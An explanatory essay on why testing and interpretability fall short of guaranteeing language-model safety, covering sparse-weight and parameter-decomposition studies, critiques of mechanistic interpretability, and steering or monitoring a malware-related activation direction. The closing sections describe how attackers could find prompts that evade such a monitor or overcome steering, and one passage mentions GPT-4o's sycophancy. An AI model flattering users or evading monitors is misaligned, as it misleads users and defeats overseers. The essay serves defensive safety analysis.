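Testing alone can't rule out a behaviour in a language model. If the behaviour never appears on n randomly chosen prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 10,000 failures a day at ten million daily requests. Even that limit applies only if real requests resemble the test prompts, and attackers deliberately choose unusual prompts.

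If the range of inputs is small enough, certification doesn't require any understanding of the mechanism. A form with three fields and 100 options per field allows a million combinations, and a computer can run the model on all of them. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, which is too many to test, so somebody would have to prove the result from the weights. The proof would have to cover everything in the model that could produce the behaviour and bound the error of every approximation it uses, and finding a circuit with high average faithfulness doesn't accomplish either.

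In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, sums up the alternative as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. That could make a very useful monitor, but it can't support a guarantee, because the dangerous concept may be among those it misses.

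### Attempts at fuller accounts

One way to get a more complete explanation is to train a model that is easier to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by forcing most of the weights in small transformers to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple, hand-picked tasks, they found circuits small enough for a person to follow connection by connection. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the largest models.

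Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead took an ordinary model apart after training. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They rewrote each of its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings, as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder Δ:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

For each token, a second network estimates the importance of each piece as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a factor m_c, anywhere from g_c to 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. A piece with g_c = 1 therefore stays as it is, while pieces with g_c = 0 can be wholly or partly removed, in any combination, and the output should hardly change.

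This rule is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to a logit. Removing both changes nothing, so a circuit without them passes the usual test. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both are important under the stricter rule. To enforce this rule, Braun and colleagues searched during training for the combinations of factors that would do the most damage.

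The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 matter at any one token. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions. Pieces in the attention layers usually extend over several heads, which suggests that anyone searching only single heads would often have been looking for the wrong kind of part. As a proof of concept, Braun and colleagues used what they had learned to rewrite how the model predicts emoticons.

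The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces active and the remainder left out. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

| Active pieces | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
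| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

All the pieces together reproduce the model well, but the ones that are supposed to matter on each token reproduce only a much weaker version of it, so the supposedly unimportant pieces must together contribute a good deal. Choosing adversarially which pieces to remove does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Braun and colleagues point out that complete robustness to such attacks may not be desirable. These combinations don't correspond to dangerous prompts, because a user can't delete parts of the model. But anyone who wanted to prove something about the model from the important pieces alone would have to account for the rest.

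Braun and colleagues have descriptions of when most of the model's pieces are active, and they traced how the pieces interact for a handful of behaviours. This is a considerable advance on studying one task at a time, but they do not claim to have explained the whole model, and much remains to be explained even though the model is small.

### Whether complete accounts are possible

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that no explanation short enough for a person to understand will ever fully capture how a large model works. It compares large models to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were accurate, it should be possible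 to build a far smaller model that does the same job. Any readable summary will therefore leave out the edge cases, which are often where the risks are.

The essay also attacks the field's record. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 studying a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They found a group of components involved in the task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay instead recommends studying and manipulating patterns of activity across many neurons, without tracing them to individual parts.

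In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to such sceptics that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also lists cases where analysis led to better models, such as the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers improve a rival type of language model. But he largely agrees with the critics about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals played a part. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests are no longer adequate.

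The argument from compression works against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but few people need one. Nobody can hold a web browser's source code in mind, but programmers can use software to check particular properties of it. An explanation of one behaviour on a limited range of inputs could be long, and a computer could do most of the checking. The point about edge cases is harder to answer, because rare inputs are the main reason for wanting a complete account. Google DeepMind similarly thinks that a model contains some clear structure that drives most behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is content to work with the clear part and find ways to limit the rest.

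AI Frontiers recommends working with directions that span many neurons instead. Using these directions to change a model's behaviour can make it safer on average, but doesn't solve the problem of edge cases, because the same uncertainty about untested inputs remains. Weather forecasts are useful without a theory of every molecule because people can tolerate a forecast that is sometimes wrong.

### One direction, three uses

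Suppose subtracting a direction from a model's activations stops the model from writing malware in response to any of 3,000 test prompts that ask for it. How much more a developer needs to find out depends on how they plan to use the direction.

A developer who wants to use the direction as an alarm for malware requests needs to know how the activation behaves along it when nobody intervenes. The test prompts show only what happens when somebody changes the activation along the direction, and a dormant direction could pass that test yet never raise an alarm. The developer therefore has to measure the projection on malware requests and on harmless ones, in languages and formats that weren't used to find the direction, and estimate how many alarms would be false when real malware requests are rare. The obvious comparison is a second model that only reads the text. For inputs from ordinary users,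 a dependable correlation is enough, whether or not the model uses the direction. But attackers will look for prompts that produce malware without raising the projection. Against them, it helps to know that the model can't easily write malware without this signal. Showing this requires ablation experiments and a search for backup mechanisms.

When a developer steers a model along a direction to stop it writing malware, the effect of the intervention is the right thing to measure, but on more than the original prompts. The developer should try rephrased requests, long conversations and deliberate attacks, compare the result with random directions and with training or instructing the model to refuse, and check whether the model still writes harmless code as well as before. The fix can work even if the direction is not part of the mechanism that normally produces malware, but that mechanism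 is then still intact, and a strong enough input may overcome the correction. Suppose the model writes malware whenever some internal quantity *a* is above 0, and steering subtracts 4 from *a*. On the test prompts, *a* never exceeds 3 before steering, so the behaviour disappears. A prompt that raises *a* to 6 leaves it at 2 after steering, and the behaviour returns. Knowing what drives *a* would help the developer look for such prompts, but the fix can be used without that knowledge as long as somebody watches for failures and can correct them.

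To claim that the behaviour cannot occur, the developer would have to show that a stays at or below 4 on every permitted input. Even that would not be enough if a second component, b, can also trigger malware but happened to be inactive on all 3,000 test prompts. The developer would need to list every route to the behaviour and establish a limit on each, using the actual weights rather than an approximation, and to redo this whenever the weights change. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and the work on the 67-million-parameter model stops well short of it. Developers who need certainty can sometimes get it by restricting the software around the model. If that software can't run code or send files, malware that the model writes can't spread from there by itself, whatever mechanism produced it.
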